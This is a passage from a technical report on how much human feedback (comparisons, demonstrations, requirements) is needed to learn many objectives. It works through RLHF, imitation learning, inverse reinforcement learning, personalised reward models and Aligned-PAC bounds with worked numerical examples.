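The largest reported saving is in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), which trained a Gemma language model with nine billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts. The baseline was ordinary offline RLHF, in which every comparison was between replies from the original model. The new method updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons. Its reward model has several output networks, and the method uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty to help choose which two replies to compare. It doesn't choose the prompts, which it takes in random order.

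Asghari and colleagues found that the new method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the baseline's performance with 200,000, a saving of more than tenfold. However, they used a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro in place of people. Its simulated answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, which people's answers may not.

They also project that one million comparisons would match a billion under the baseline, a thousandfold saving. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment had only 200,000 training prompts. For it to hold, every tenfold increase in the new method's comparisons would have to match roughly a 150-fold increase in the baseline's. The saving keeps growing in the threshold example with a fixed error rate. But if most of the remaining mistakes are close calls, the number of comparisons needed may grow like 1/ε² under both methods, and the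 saving would level off.

Even the tenfold figure reflects several changes, including continuous updating, which lets people compare replies written by the improved model, and a small constant added to the training signal, which stops performance from collapsing after a while. To isolate the value of choosing questions, one would compare the full method with an otherwise identical one that picks two of the current model's replies at random. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier studies of active exploration reported savings of two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts.

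*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares chosen and random questions more directly and reports little or no benefit from choosing. Its experiments use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The selection method favoured prompts the model was most uncertain about, then filtered pairs of replies by their difference in estimated reward. The paper suggests that choosing helps little because the current model's replies are already varied enough to be informative and pretraining has already taught it much of what it needs. The experiments cover one selection method and models of up to seven billion parameters, so a better method might still help. The two papers are compatible if most of DeepMind's saving came from updating the models continuously.

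### Asking something richer than a comparison

An assistant could also ask more informative questions. Suppose it must send each customer's request to one of sixteen departments. If it asks about one department at a time, such as "Is this for billing?", each "no" rules out only that department, and it may take fifteen questions to find the right one. If it can ask whether the right department is among a chosen eight, and keep halving the remaining departments in this way, four questions are enough.

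In *PAC Learning with Query Feedback*, Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) study a learner that receives random situations and may ask one yes-or-no question about each. They define a query dimension, which measures how many questions it takes to separate the labels that the hypothesis class leaves open. For 100 kinds of request with unrelated answers, the query dimension is 1,500 if the learner can name only one department at a time and 400 if it can name any group. If the query dimension is Q, the learner needs at least on the order of Q/ε examples, and Q²/ε are enough, apart from logarithmic factors. Q/ε are enough if the permitted questions can always split the remaining labels fairly evenly.

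Better questions therefore reduce Q, but the factor 1/ε remains because the situations still arise by chance. In the threshold example, the learner could choose which dose to ask about, so the number of questions fell from 1/ε to log(1/ε).

People can also explain their choices in words, which could convey much more than one bit. In the heart transplant study, 13 participants did so, and Zilberstein and colleagues gave three language models these explanations along with the participants' answers. The best language model predicted 79.2% of the check answers, and the learned weights predicted 82.3%. That is a difference of four answers out of 130, which is too small to show that explanations made predictions worse, but there was no sign that they helped.

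## How many demonstrations are needed, in one task and over many?

Unlike a comparison, a demonstration shows a decision at every step, and a learner can use it in two ways. It can copy what the expert did in each state, or it can use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward behind the expert's behaviour and then work out how to earn that reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give driving as an example of why demonstrations are useful. They could drive competently, but they did not believe they could write down how much weight a good driver gives to speed, following distance and staying in lane.

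### When copying errors compound

Copying treats demonstrations as ordinary labelled examples, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. But the learner's actions affect which states it meets next. Suppose a robot picks the right action in 99.9% of the states an expert visits, but a single mistake takes it somewhere no demonstration covered, and it achieves nothing for the rest of the run. In a run of 100 steps, it loses about 5 steps on average. In a run of 200 steps, it loses about 19. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss, because the robot is more likely to make a mistake in a longer run, and each such mistake wastes more steps on average.

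In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a bound on the loss that grows with the square of the run's length. They proposed training over several episodes in which control passes gradually from the expert to the learner, so that the learner also trains on states its own behaviour leads to.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the square is often avoidable, even when the expert only supplies recordings. They treat a whole run as one example. Until its first mistake, the learner visits the same states as the expert would, so the chance of a mistake somewhere in the run is the same whether the learner or the expert is in control. If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R, the learner loses at most R times that chance on average.

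The finite-class formula can then give the number of runs needed instead of the number of situations. Suppose the robot must decide at each step whether to stop or go, and the expert follows one of the 3^40 conjunctions over forty features. After 939 demonstrations, a rule that fits all of them will, with 95% confidence, make a mistake in at most 5% of new runs. The bound is the same whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand. A rule with an independent 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step would make a mistake in 63% of runs of 1,000 steps, so it would almost certainly have failed to fit at least one of the demonstrations.

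The theorem also covers learners that assign probabilities to actions. If Π is the set of candidate policies and n the number of demonstrations, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n.

In the same example, about 7,600 demonstrations keep the loss below 5% of R. If each of H steps can earn up to 1, R equals H, so the loss still grows in proportion to H. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in general, even one that can consult the expert throughout training.

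The number of demonstrations needed depends on length again if the expert follows a separate, unrelated rule at each step. A run of 100 steps then has (3^40)^100 possible combinations of rules, and the finite-class formula gives about 88,000 demonstrations instead of 939. Corrections during training can help in this case if a single wrong action does limited damage once the expert takes over. Length also matters more if the expert sometimes acts at random. The guaranteed loss then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, and when R equals H, the number of demonstrations needed to keep it below a fixed amount can grow in proportion to H².

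The bound also assumes that one of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies learners that cannot match the expert and trains them on the states they reach themselves.

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. As the runs got longer, with the reward scaled to their length, the loss from a given number of demonstrations stayed level for the robot and fell slightly for the game. The experts were trained programs, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with human demonstrators, who are inconsistent.

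### Matching what the expert achieves

Inferring a reward can take far fewer demonstrations than copying if the reward has a simple form. Abbeel and Ng assume the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, where each feature is between 0 and 1 and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor below 1.

Under this assumption, the value of a policy π is w · μ(π), where w is the list of weights and μ(π) is the list of discounted feature totals that the policy produces on average. If a learner's totals are close to the expert's, its value must be close too:

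|w · μ(π) − w · μ(expert)| ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖.

The learner doesn't need to know w. If it spends as much time in each lane as the expert does and collides with other cars as rarely, it drives about as well as the expert by any weighting of lanes and collisions.

To find such a policy, the learner looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy tried so far by the largest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the policies tried, and repeats until no weights give the expert a margin above a small limit. Some mixture of these policies then closely matches the expert's totals. This procedure requires computation and a model of how the environment responds to actions, but no further human effort.

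The expert has to give enough demonstrations to estimate the d totals. Half of the permitted loss ε covers the error in these estimates, and the other half covers the search. It is enough for each total to be within ε/(2√d) of its true value. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all d totals gives a sufficient number of demonstrations:

m ≥ 2d / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2d/δ).

The bound does not depend on the number of states. About 19,200 demonstrations suffice if there are fifteen features, δ = 0.05, and the designers accept a loss of a tenth of the largest possible discounted reward (ε(1 − γ) = 0.1).

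In practice, the method needed far fewer demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng built a highway simulator with fifteen features, and one of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, including a careful style and one that hit as many cars as possible. From a single demonstration of each style, the learner produced recognisably similar driving. The researchers judged this by eye, since nobody had specified a true reward, and they also chose the final policies by inspection.

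In a second experiment, on a grid of 16,384 squares with 64 features, feature matching came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while methods that copied actions needed far more. A learner that only repeated the expert's moves had nothing to copy on squares the expert had not visited.

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites a later, tighter bound by Syed and Schapire. But tighter bounds don't remove the dependence on the designers' choice of features. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) points out that the method implicitly assumes the features are on the right scale. If the designers multiply one feature by a thousand, the learner will match that feature closely and may neglect the others.

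### Why one environment is not enough

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, presents feature matching as a way to deal with this problem. The method works as long as the learner stays in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations.

Suppose a robot delivers medicine in a hospital and can go along the corridor or through a ward. Reward A subtracts 1 for every minute the delivery takes. Reward B subtracts 1 for every minute and 2 for every patient the robot wakes.

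| Building | Route | Minutes | Patients woken | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Corridor | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| First | Ward | 4 | 3 | −4 | −10 |
| Second | Corridor | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Second | Ward | 2 | 3 | −2 | −8 |

In the first building, a nurse with either reward takes the corridor, so a thousand demonstrations there would provide no more evidence about sleeping patients than one. In the second building, the robot should go through the ward under reward A and along the corridor under reward B. It couldn't work out which route to take by copying the nurse, because "take the corridor" and "take the faster route" describe her behaviour in the first building equally well.

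A and B are two of infinitely many possibilities, because any penalty for waking patients, including none, is consistent with what the nurse did in the first building. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the full set of rewards under which a given policy is best.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards lead to the same best behaviour in every possible task if and only if they differ by the same constant in every state. Any other difference changes the best behaviour in some task, so a demonstration in that task can reveal it. For example, if the nurse takes the corridor in the second building, we can infer that she considers waking a patient worse than a delay of two thirds of a minute. A demonstration in another building with different distances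 could narrow the range further.

### One hidden reward, many tasks

Amin and colleagues turn this into a method for learning across a sequence of tasks. Each task has its own environment and known reward R, such as a reward for parking the car. The human also has a hidden reward θ, which is the same in every task and might include courtesy to pedestrians and other drivers. In this report's terms, θ is a single objective, however many situations the tasks add.

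In each task, the agent proposes a policy. The human accepts it if its value, measured by θ + R, is within ε of the best possible. Otherwise the proposal counts as an error, and the human demonstrates the best policy. An adversary who knows the agent's method may choose the tasks and their order.

As before, θ is a list of d weights, each between −1 and 1. A policy's features form a list x, whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The agent keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched or flattened ball in d dimensions, that always contains θ. It acts as if the ellipsoid's centre c were θ.

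Suppose the agent proposes a policy with features x and the human demonstrates one with features x′. Since the agent made an error,

(θ + R) · (x′ − x) > ε.

The agent chose x because it looked best from the centre, so

(c + R) · (x′ − x) ≤ 0.

Subtracting the second inequality from the first removes the known reward and leaves

(θ − c) · (x′ − x) > ε.

The true weights therefore lie on one side of a plane through the centre. The agent discards the other half of the ellipsoid and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half. With one weight, the ellipsoid is an interval and each error halves it. With more weights, the new ellipsoid also includes some of the discarded region, so progress is slower. By a standard result, the volume shrinks by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d + 1))). With twenty weights, each error removes at least 2.3% of the volume.

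The volume cannot shrink forever. Any weights θ′ on the discarded side satisfy (θ′ − c) · (x′ − x) < 0, so

(θ − θ′) · (x′ − x) > ε.

The sizes of the entries in x′ − x add up to at most 2. At least one weight in θ′ must therefore differ from the true one by more than ε/2, and the agent never discards weights closer to the truth than that. The ellipsoid always contains a ball of radius ε/4, while the first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d. The ratio of their volumes is (4√d/ε)^d, so

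number of errors ≤ 2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d/ε).

With twenty weights and ε = 0.1, the agent makes at most 4,356 errors. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises the limit to about 6,290.

Amin and colleagues prove that every method makes at least on the order of d × ln(1/ε) errors on some sequence of tasks. In their construction, each task asks about one weight, and an adversary sets the known reward so that the weight is equally likely to lie on either side of the point where the decision changes, which leaves the agent to guess. After a task for each of the d weights, every weight's possible range has halved, and the adversary starts again. With twenty weights and ε = 0.1, any agent makes 25 errors on average over eighty tasks. The gap between 25 and 4,356 leaves a lot of room for better methods.

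The human also has to demonstrate more than a single run, because the theorem assumes the demonstration shows how often the best policy visits each state on average. In a version that uses single runs, the human starts where the agent went wrong, because a run from the usual starting point might never reach that point. One run may be unrepresentative, so the agent collects a batch of errors before each cut. Using batches raises the bound by a factor of about 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

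### Why the errors run out

The upper bound does not depend on the number of tasks, because an accepted proposal requires no demonstration and each error uses up part of a limited volume. The bound of 4,356 errors would be the same for a thousand tasks or a billion. Unlike a PAC guarantee, it holds even if future tasks don't resemble past ones.

This assumes that the same d weights apply in every task. If every hundredth task introduced a consideration that none of the features described, d would keep growing, and the errors would grow with it. Unrelated objectives again multiply the bound by M, and the bound can again depend on the number of situations, because d can grow with that number. If each of 10,000 states has its own reward, d is 9,999 and the bound is about 1.7 billion errors.

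The human must also be consistent. A demonstration worse than the agent's own proposal can remove the true weights from the ellipsoid, and the guarantee then fails.

The bound limits the number of demonstrations but not the amount of supervision, because the human has to check every proposal, including the acceptable ones. At ten minutes each, 4,356 demonstrations take about 730 hours. Checking a million tasks at ten seconds each takes about 2,800 hours, and that total keeps rising with the number of tasks. Amin and colleagues reply that the check needs only a yes or no, and that an error the human fails to notice arguably shouldn't count as one. That reply is weaker where errors have delayed or hidden effects. They also prove that once no possible task could cause another error, the agent has found every weight to within ε, and checking could stop. But an agent that doesn't choose its tasks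 can't bring this about.

The bound also doesn't determine when the errors will occur. An agent might handle a million deliveries correctly and make its first error about sleeping patients on the next one, so its record up to then wouldn't show that it had learned the relevant weight.

More recent work on online inverse linear optimization, where the learner sees the expert's choice after every task, limits the total loss instead of the number of errors. Earlier bounds on the total mostly grew with the number of tasks, though slowly enough that the average loss still shrank. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient method whose total loss is at most proportional to d, however many tasks follow. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) reduces this bound to less than 13√d,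 which is the best possible apart from the constant.

These figures assume that the list of weights has length at most 1. With the larger weights that Amin and colleagues allow, the total loss is below 13d, or 260 for twenty weights, so fewer than 2,600 tasks can involve a loss above 0.1. This is better than the ellipsoid's limit of 4,356. For losses above 0.01, however, the limit is 26,000, much worse than the ellipsoid's 6,290. A limit on total loss also still allows infinitely many tiny errors. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) gives a method that makes only finitely many errors, including tiny ones, when the available actions are lists of whole numbers.

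### Demonstrations or comparisons?

A comparison of two options conveys at most one bit, while a demonstration that picks one of sixteen routes conveys at most four. For the 3^40 conjunctions, the counting bound therefore falls from 64 comparisons to 16 such demonstrations. But a demonstration adds nothing if the learner could already predict the expert's choice.

A long demonstration may convey more because it contains more decisions. Amin and colleagues show this in a setting where the agent chooses the tasks. In every state, the agent offers the human a choice between staying and moving to a reference state. It adjusts the known reward so that each demonstration halves the range of possible values for every state's hidden reward. Four demonstrations determine the rewards of 10,000 states to within 0.1, but each one must show what the human would do from 9,999 states, so together they contain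 39,996 yes-or-no decisions.

The ellipsoid method uses much less of the information in each demonstration. Its proof requires only a single comparison, that the human's policy beats the agent's by more than ε. The human could therefore point to any sufficiently better option without finding the best one. Cai and colleagues also note that their expert needn't choose optimally, as long as the expert's choice is at least as good as the learner's by the expert's own standard.

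Accounting for human effort may reverse the advantage of demonstrations over comparisons. If writing a good reply takes ten minutes and comparing two takes one, a demonstration is worth writing only if it teaches at least as much as ten comparisons. It may well do so at the start of training. One demonstration of parallel parking shows the learner what good parking looks like, while comparing two hopeless attempts reveals little about it. In the terms of the bounds on comparisons, the demonstration supplies coverage of the best behaviour. Once the learner parks well, another demonstration may look much like its own attempts, and comparing two of those attempts can be more informative.

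People can't demonstrate some tasks. Few could control every joint of a walking robot by hand, but many could say which of two gaits looks steadier. A learner trained to copy an expert also isn't trained to outperform them, and Foster and colleagues measure its loss against the expert's performance instead of the best possible. Inferring the reward could let the learner do better, but the expert's mistakes then become a problem, because the learner can't separate preferences from irrationality from behaviour alone. The ellipsoid method needs only a better option, so an agent could also generate several policies and let a person who can't do the task choose among them. This fails if no alternative is better by more than ε, or if the person can't recognise the one that is.

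## How much can tasks and people share?

If people have M objectives with nothing in common, the feedback needed grows in proportion to M. But most objectives have something in common. Someone judging medical advice and someone judging recipes may both want replies that are accurate, clear and short, and differ only in how much each quality matters to them.

Suppose each of M rewards is a weighted sum of the same d features. A learner that treats the rewards separately has to find M × d weights. Now suppose every reward depends on the features only through the same k combinations of them. The learner then has to find d × k numbers once to define the combinations, plus k weights for each reward, for a total of d × k + M × k. The table compares the two totals for d = 1,000 and k = 10.

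| Objectives (M) | Unknowns if learned separately | Unknowns if shared | Shared, per objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 1,010 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 11,000 | 110 |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 110,000 | 11 |
| 1 million | 1 billion | 10.01 million | 10.01 |

With ten objectives, sharing saves nothing, because defining the combinations takes as many unknowns as learning every weight directly. With 10,000 objectives, sharing reduces the number of unknowns from 10 million to 110,000. Each new objective adds a hundredth as many unknowns as it would without sharing, but the total still grows with M. Of the 110,000 unknowns, 100,000 are the M × k weights that belong to individual objectives, so doubling M would nearly double the total.

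### Learning from a population of tasks

Designers usually choose the hypothesis class, which has to be large enough to contain a good rule and small enough to learn from a reasonable number of examples. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) studies a learner that makes this choice from data. The learner draws tasks at random from an environment, which is a probability distribution over tasks. It then draws examples from each task and looks for a single hypothesis class that contains a good rule for every one of them. In the example above, each way of choosing ten combinations is a hypothesis class, and each list of ten weights is a rule within it.

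Baxter proves that if a class works well on enough training tasks, it will also work well on new tasks from the same environment, provided the family of classes is not too rich. This is a PAC guarantee at two levels, since the learner needs both enough tasks and enough examples of each. His earlier paper *Learning Model Bias* gives an upper bound of the form a + b/M on the number of examples per task, for suitable environments. Here a is the number of examples each task needs once the learner has a good class, and b is the number needed to find that class, which is split across the M tasks. The last column of the table has the same form, with a = 10 and b = 10,000.

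Like any PAC guarantee, this one is about an average over a fixed distribution, so the learned class may contain no good rule for a rare kind of task. The ellipsoid method in the previous section doesn't have this limit, but it assumes that the human reward is the same for every task.

### When the observed tasks are too alike

A large number of tasks is not enough if they all use the shared features in the same way. Suppose a reply has four measured features: citations, caveats, greetings and jokes. Every reward depends on two combinations of them, rigour (citations plus caveats) and warmth (greetings plus jokes). The developers collect comparisons for a hundred objectives, and in every one of them rigour and warmth happen to have equal weight. Each reward is then some multiple of

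citations + caveats + greetings + jokes,

so the learner finds one shared feature instead of two.

The next objective is drafting letters to a court, where rigour has a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of −1. A letter with two citations and nothing else has a true reward of 2, and one with two jokes has a true reward of −2. The learned feature equals 2 for both letters, so they get the same predicted reward whatever weight it is given. More comparisons of court letters won't help while the shared feature stays fixed, and neither will another thousand objectives like the first hundred. A single objective that rewarded rigour alone would have revealed the missing feature.

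Small differences between objectives help only a little. If one objective has weights of 1 and 1 and another has weights of 1 and 0.9, the learner can recover warmth by subtracting the second reward from the first and multiplying by ten, but this also multiplies the errors in the two estimates by ten. Such errors typically shrink with the square root of the number of comparisons, so the learner needs about 100 times as many comparisons as it would if the second objective had weights of 1 and 0.

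Later theory makes this precise with a diversity condition. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) put each objective's k weights in a column of a matrix. If each of the M columns has length 1, their squared lengths add up to M, and an even spread would put M/k in each of the k directions. The condition requires the direction in which the columns vary least to have at least a constant fraction of M/k. It can't hold with fewer than k objectives.

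### Pooling many people's answers

The same mathematics applies when the objectives belong to different people. Park and colleagues model each person's reward as k weights on k shared features, which the learner derives from a pre-trained language model. The learner fits the features and everyone's weights together, by maximum likelihood on the pooled answers. For a new person, it keeps the features and fits only the k weights.

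Suppose M people each answer n comparisons, and the shared features are linear combinations of d known ones. Leaving aside constants, logarithms, coverage and the limits on rewards, the number of comparisons per person in their upper bound is proportional to

k² × (1 + d/M) / ε².

With d = 1,000 and k = 10, the numerator is 1,100 for 100 people and 110 for 10,000. It would be about 1,000 if each person's reward were learned separately, so the bound shows no saving until there are more than 100 people. The bound for a new person has almost the same form, but that person's answers determine only the k weights. They can't correct error in the shared features, and the size of that error depends on how much the earlier people answered.

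Park and colleagues also prove a lower bound. On some problems, each person must supply on the order of k/ε² comparisons, no matter how many other people have answered. The numerator k is 10 in the example, so the upper bound may be ten times too high, but the M × k term is unavoidable in the worst case.

Their other method sorts people into K groups and learns one reward for each, assigning each person to the group whose reward best explains their answers. Using fewer groups gives each one more data but makes it more likely to combine people who disagree, and more comparisons don't reduce the error this causes. The guarantee is also weaker than the one for individual weights. Halving the part of the loss that does shrink with more comparisons takes 16 times as many, rather than four times. Park and colleagues attribute this mainly to the proof, which has to allow for every possible assignment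 of people to groups.

They tested both methods on comparisons of Reddit post summaries, using the five labellers who had answered most often. Each labeller supplied 5,373 comparisons for training and 1,238 for testing. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, individual rewards and two-group rewards both predicted answers significantly better than one reward for everyone, but this required adjusting the model's upper layers. Individual weights on features from a frozen model did worse, so the existing features were apparently not the right ones to share. The experiment shows little about saving feedback, because five people can vary in at most five directions and each answered thousands of questions.

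### New people as mixtures of typical ones

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for personalised reward models that restricts people's preferences further. In one version, each person has an ideal point, like the listeners in Jamieson and Nowak's model, and prefers replies closer to it. The learner uses everyone's answers to construct the space in which distance is measured. Each ideal point must also be a weighted average of K prototypes that everyone shares, so the learner needs to learn only the weights for each person. For example, if the two prototypes are summaries of 100 and 200 words, a person who wants 125 words has a weight of 3/4 on the first and 1/4 on the second.

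For people in the training data, the theory covers a linear version of this model. Apart from constants and logarithms, each person needs on the order of

(d²/M + Kd/M + K) / ε²

comparisons. The d² comes from learning the distances, because a general linear map on d features has d² entries. With d = 1,000 and K = 5, the numerator is about 1,010 for 1,000 people and about 6 for a million. The saving is very large, but only once the number of people is comparable to d². Without prototypes, an earlier bound for the same setting leaves each person with on the order of d comparisons even then.

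For new people, the error bound is a sum of two terms:

√((d² + dK²)/M) + √(K/n),

where n is the number of comparisons the new person answers. The first term depends on how many people the learner trained on and not on how much each of them answered, which is Baxter's requirement for enough tasks in another form. To bring it below 0.1 with d = 1,000 would take on the order of 100 million people. The bound is therefore much too loose to plan with, but it does separate the two costs. New people pay for K proportions, and the earlier ones must already have paid for everything else.

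Chen and colleagues tested PAL on a version of the Reddit data with artificial preferences. Most of the simulated people prefer the longer of two summaries, and the rest prefer the shorter. PAL used ten comparisons from each new person. The table gives the share of preferences each method predicted correctly.

| Method | People in the training data | New people |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 58.9% | 55.4% |
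| Earlier personalised method, by individual | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| Earlier personalised method, five groups | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| PAL, frozen language model | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| PAL, adjustable language model | 92.8% | 91.6% |

The gap of 36 percentage points for new people is less impressive than it looks, partly because the earlier method treats all new people alike and ignores their answers. Ten comparisons are enough here because there are only two kinds of people, who want opposite things, so a single reliable comparison would show which kind a new person is.

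PAL correctly predicted 70.0% of real choices between images, compared with 68.0% for the best earlier model trained on the same data. But it beat the earlier model even with a single prototype, so the gain didn't come from personalisation. Chen and colleagues suspect that the data contain little disagreement, partly because labellers in such projects follow strict rubrics. When they added red and blue filters to the images and gave two simulated groups opposite tastes in colour, PAL reached 95.2% and a single shared model reached 75.4%.

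PAL also has a version of the diversity problem, because it can only represent a person as an average of others. If those others want summaries of 100 and 200 words, the closest PAL can come to someone who wants 20 is 100, however many questions that person answers.

### Values that have nothing to share

*Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, 2024) studies a case at the other extreme. It analyses how a model learns M values, such as avoiding risk or being open-minded, through direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. For each value, the model learns to distinguish q statements that someone with that value would make from q that such a person would reject. Examples of one value help little with another because the values lie in perpendicular directions in the model's final layer.

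After a short period of training, their bound on the error is

error ≤ 2M × q² × e^(−q/45).

With ten values, the bound falls below 5% when q is about 880, consistent with Im and Li's figure of more than 875. With 10,000 values, q must be about 1,220. A thousand times as many values therefore requires only 39% more examples per value. The total, 2Mq, rises from about 17,600 to 24.4 million, slightly faster than M. The extra logarithm is usual in a guarantee that covers every value at once, and Park and colleagues' bound for known people contains one for the same reason.

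Im and Li conclude that the number of examples per value must grow with log M. Their theorem is only an upper bound, so fewer examples might do. The figure of 875 also needs care. The theorem holds with a probability of at least

1 − 8M × q^(9/4) × e^(−s),

where s is at most q^(3/4)/256. At q = 875 and M = 10 this lower limit is far below zero, so it promises nothing. It can't reach 95% until q exceeds about 180,000. The result is better evidence that the requirement per value grows slowly than that it is small.

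The theorem covers single-token answers and training that changes only the model's last layer. Im and Li checked the assumption about directions on statements that express different personas. In a Llama model, the personas were nearly perpendicular once they subtracted what all the statements had in common. They also trained three models on up to 16 personas and found that test error rose almost linearly with the number of personas. This fits their prediction that models learn each value more slowly when there are more values. But it doesn't test the logarithm, which would require measuring how many examples each value needs for a fixed error.

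### Using what a person has already revealed

Once the features are known, a learner can also ask fewer questions by working out what a person's earlier answers imply. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses an automatic evaluator to score each reply on correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning. Suppose a user once preferred a reply that scored 0.2 higher on correctness and 0.1 lower on clarity than the alternative, and another time preferred one that scored 0.1 higher on clarity and the same on everything else. If the user's reward is a weighted sum of the scores, the learner can infer without asking that the user would accept a loss of 0.1 in clarity for a gain of 0.3 in correctness, because that change equals 1.5 times the first difference plus half the second.

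Zhang and colleagues call the set of all improvements that follow in this way a preference cone. For each request, their method generates eight replies and discards any that is clearly worse than another according to the cone. Different trade-offs can be consistent with the cone, and the method then asks about the two remaining replies whose comparison depends most on which of these trade-offs is used.

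Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, all but about (log T)² of the first T questions compare two replies that the cone could not rule out, so the share of wasted questions shrinks towards zero. But they state that this does not establish how many labels the method needs to reach a target policy reward, since the learner may gain more from some of the remaining questions than from others. A learner could keep asking about small trade-offs between correctness and clarity, never ask about conciseness, and still satisfy the theorem. The guarantee is also relative to the learner's cone, which is built from noisy answers and may not match what the user wants.

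In the experiments, a language model took the place of the user. With the same number of comparisons, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model won 60.7% of its contests on one standard benchmark after training with the method, compared with 59.0% after ordinary online training. On another benchmark, the figures were 56.0% and 54.7%. The method also produced gains with three other language models as the simulated user, though one gain was only 0.6 percentage points. These results measure differences in quality with the number of labels held fixed, so they don't show how many labels the method saves.

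### Telling from data how the cost will grow

New objectives need the least feedback when they fall into a fixed number of known groups, because placing one in the right group may take only a few comparisons. If objectives are instead new weightings of k known features, each needs on the order of k comparisons. In both cases, the total number of comparisons grows linearly with the number of objectives, M, but the number per objective is small.

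The saving disappears if new objectives keep requiring new features. Suppose one objective in ten introduces a feature that none of the others used. With 10,000 objectives, k would be 1,000, and the shared method would have 11 million unknowns, compared with 10 million for learning every objective separately.

The difficulty of collecting feedback also depends on who has to give it. When the objectives are the preferences of 10,000 users, each user can supply the few dozen comparisons that concern them. The number of people available then grows with the work, which doesn't happen when one developer writes 10,000 requirements for a single system.

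Developers can find out which case they are in by setting some objectives aside. They would learn the shared features from the remaining objectives, freeze them, and then fit only the k weights for each objective they set aside, using more and more comparisons. They would also fit a model that can adjust all d weights. If both models level off at the same accuracy, the shared features are sufficient for those objectives. If the frozen model levels off lower, a feature is missing, either because the training objectives were too alike or because the new ones are different. If the training objectives were too alike, adding more varied ones should close the gap.

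Repeating this with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 objectives would show how k changes. At each size, the developers can choose the k that best predicts held-out answers, much as Chen and colleagues propose choosing the number of prototypes to measure how varied people are. If k stays near ten, each further objective will probably need little extra feedback, but if k rises in proportion to M, sharing won't reduce the total much. The comparisons must also be able to reveal differences between people. Labellers who all follow the same rubric will seem to need only one reward function, even if they would disagree about replies written for themselves.

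## How many requirements must be tested before the untested ones can be trusted?

If every new objective needs its own feedback, a system will always face some objectives that nobody has given feedback on. Its developers may still hope that if it meets a few hundred requirements, it will meet the others too. To study whether this holds, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose what they call Aligned-PAC learning, which treats requirements the way ordinary PAC learning treats examples. Developers draw some requirements at random and use them to estimate how the system does on the rest.

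### Requirements with a pass mark

A requirement, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call a proxy, has three parts: a loss that scores behaviour, a distribution of examples on which to measure it, and a threshold τ, the highest acceptable average loss. The requirements themselves come from a distribution T. The aim is to find a system h that minimises

Pr[average loss of h on the requirement > τ], with the requirement drawn from T.

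In the earlier example of the self-driving car, separating hazard avoidance from imitation doesn't help if the developers then average the two losses. Suppose T contains two equally likely requirements, with these results for two models:

| | Imitation loss (limit 0.30) | Collision rate in hazards (limit 0.01) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| Model B | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.145 |

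Model A has the better average, although it crashes in 15% of hazardous situations. Under the Aligned-PAC objective, it violates half of the requirements, while model B violates none. Better imitation can't compensate for the crashes, because reducing a loss that is already below the threshold doesn't improve the objective. Hazards can also make up half of T even if they are rare on the road.

Averages hide failures in written work too. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), a four-billion-parameter language model trained on about 900 expert-written examples met 73.4% of the criteria on new prompts. The median training prompt had 19 criteria. If the model had a 73.4% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would meet all of them on only 0.3% of prompts with 19 criteria. Failures probably cluster in some prompts, so the true share may be much higher, but it can't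 be calculated from the average alone.

Under Aligned-PAC, each requirement is still an average over its own examples. A car could stay within the 1% collision limit and hit every cyclist if cyclists appear in only 0.5% of the hazards. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) studies a stricter standard, under which a system must satisfy each requirement on practically every example.

Sampling now happens twice, so there are two numbers to track. The sample complexity is the total number of examples, and the proxy complexity is the number of requirements. A million examples of stop signs provide no direct evidence about cyclists, so more examples can't simply replace more requirements. Adding a requirement may also take much more human effort than adding an example. Someone has to decide what a new requirement means and how to score it, but a program may then be able to score thousands of examples.

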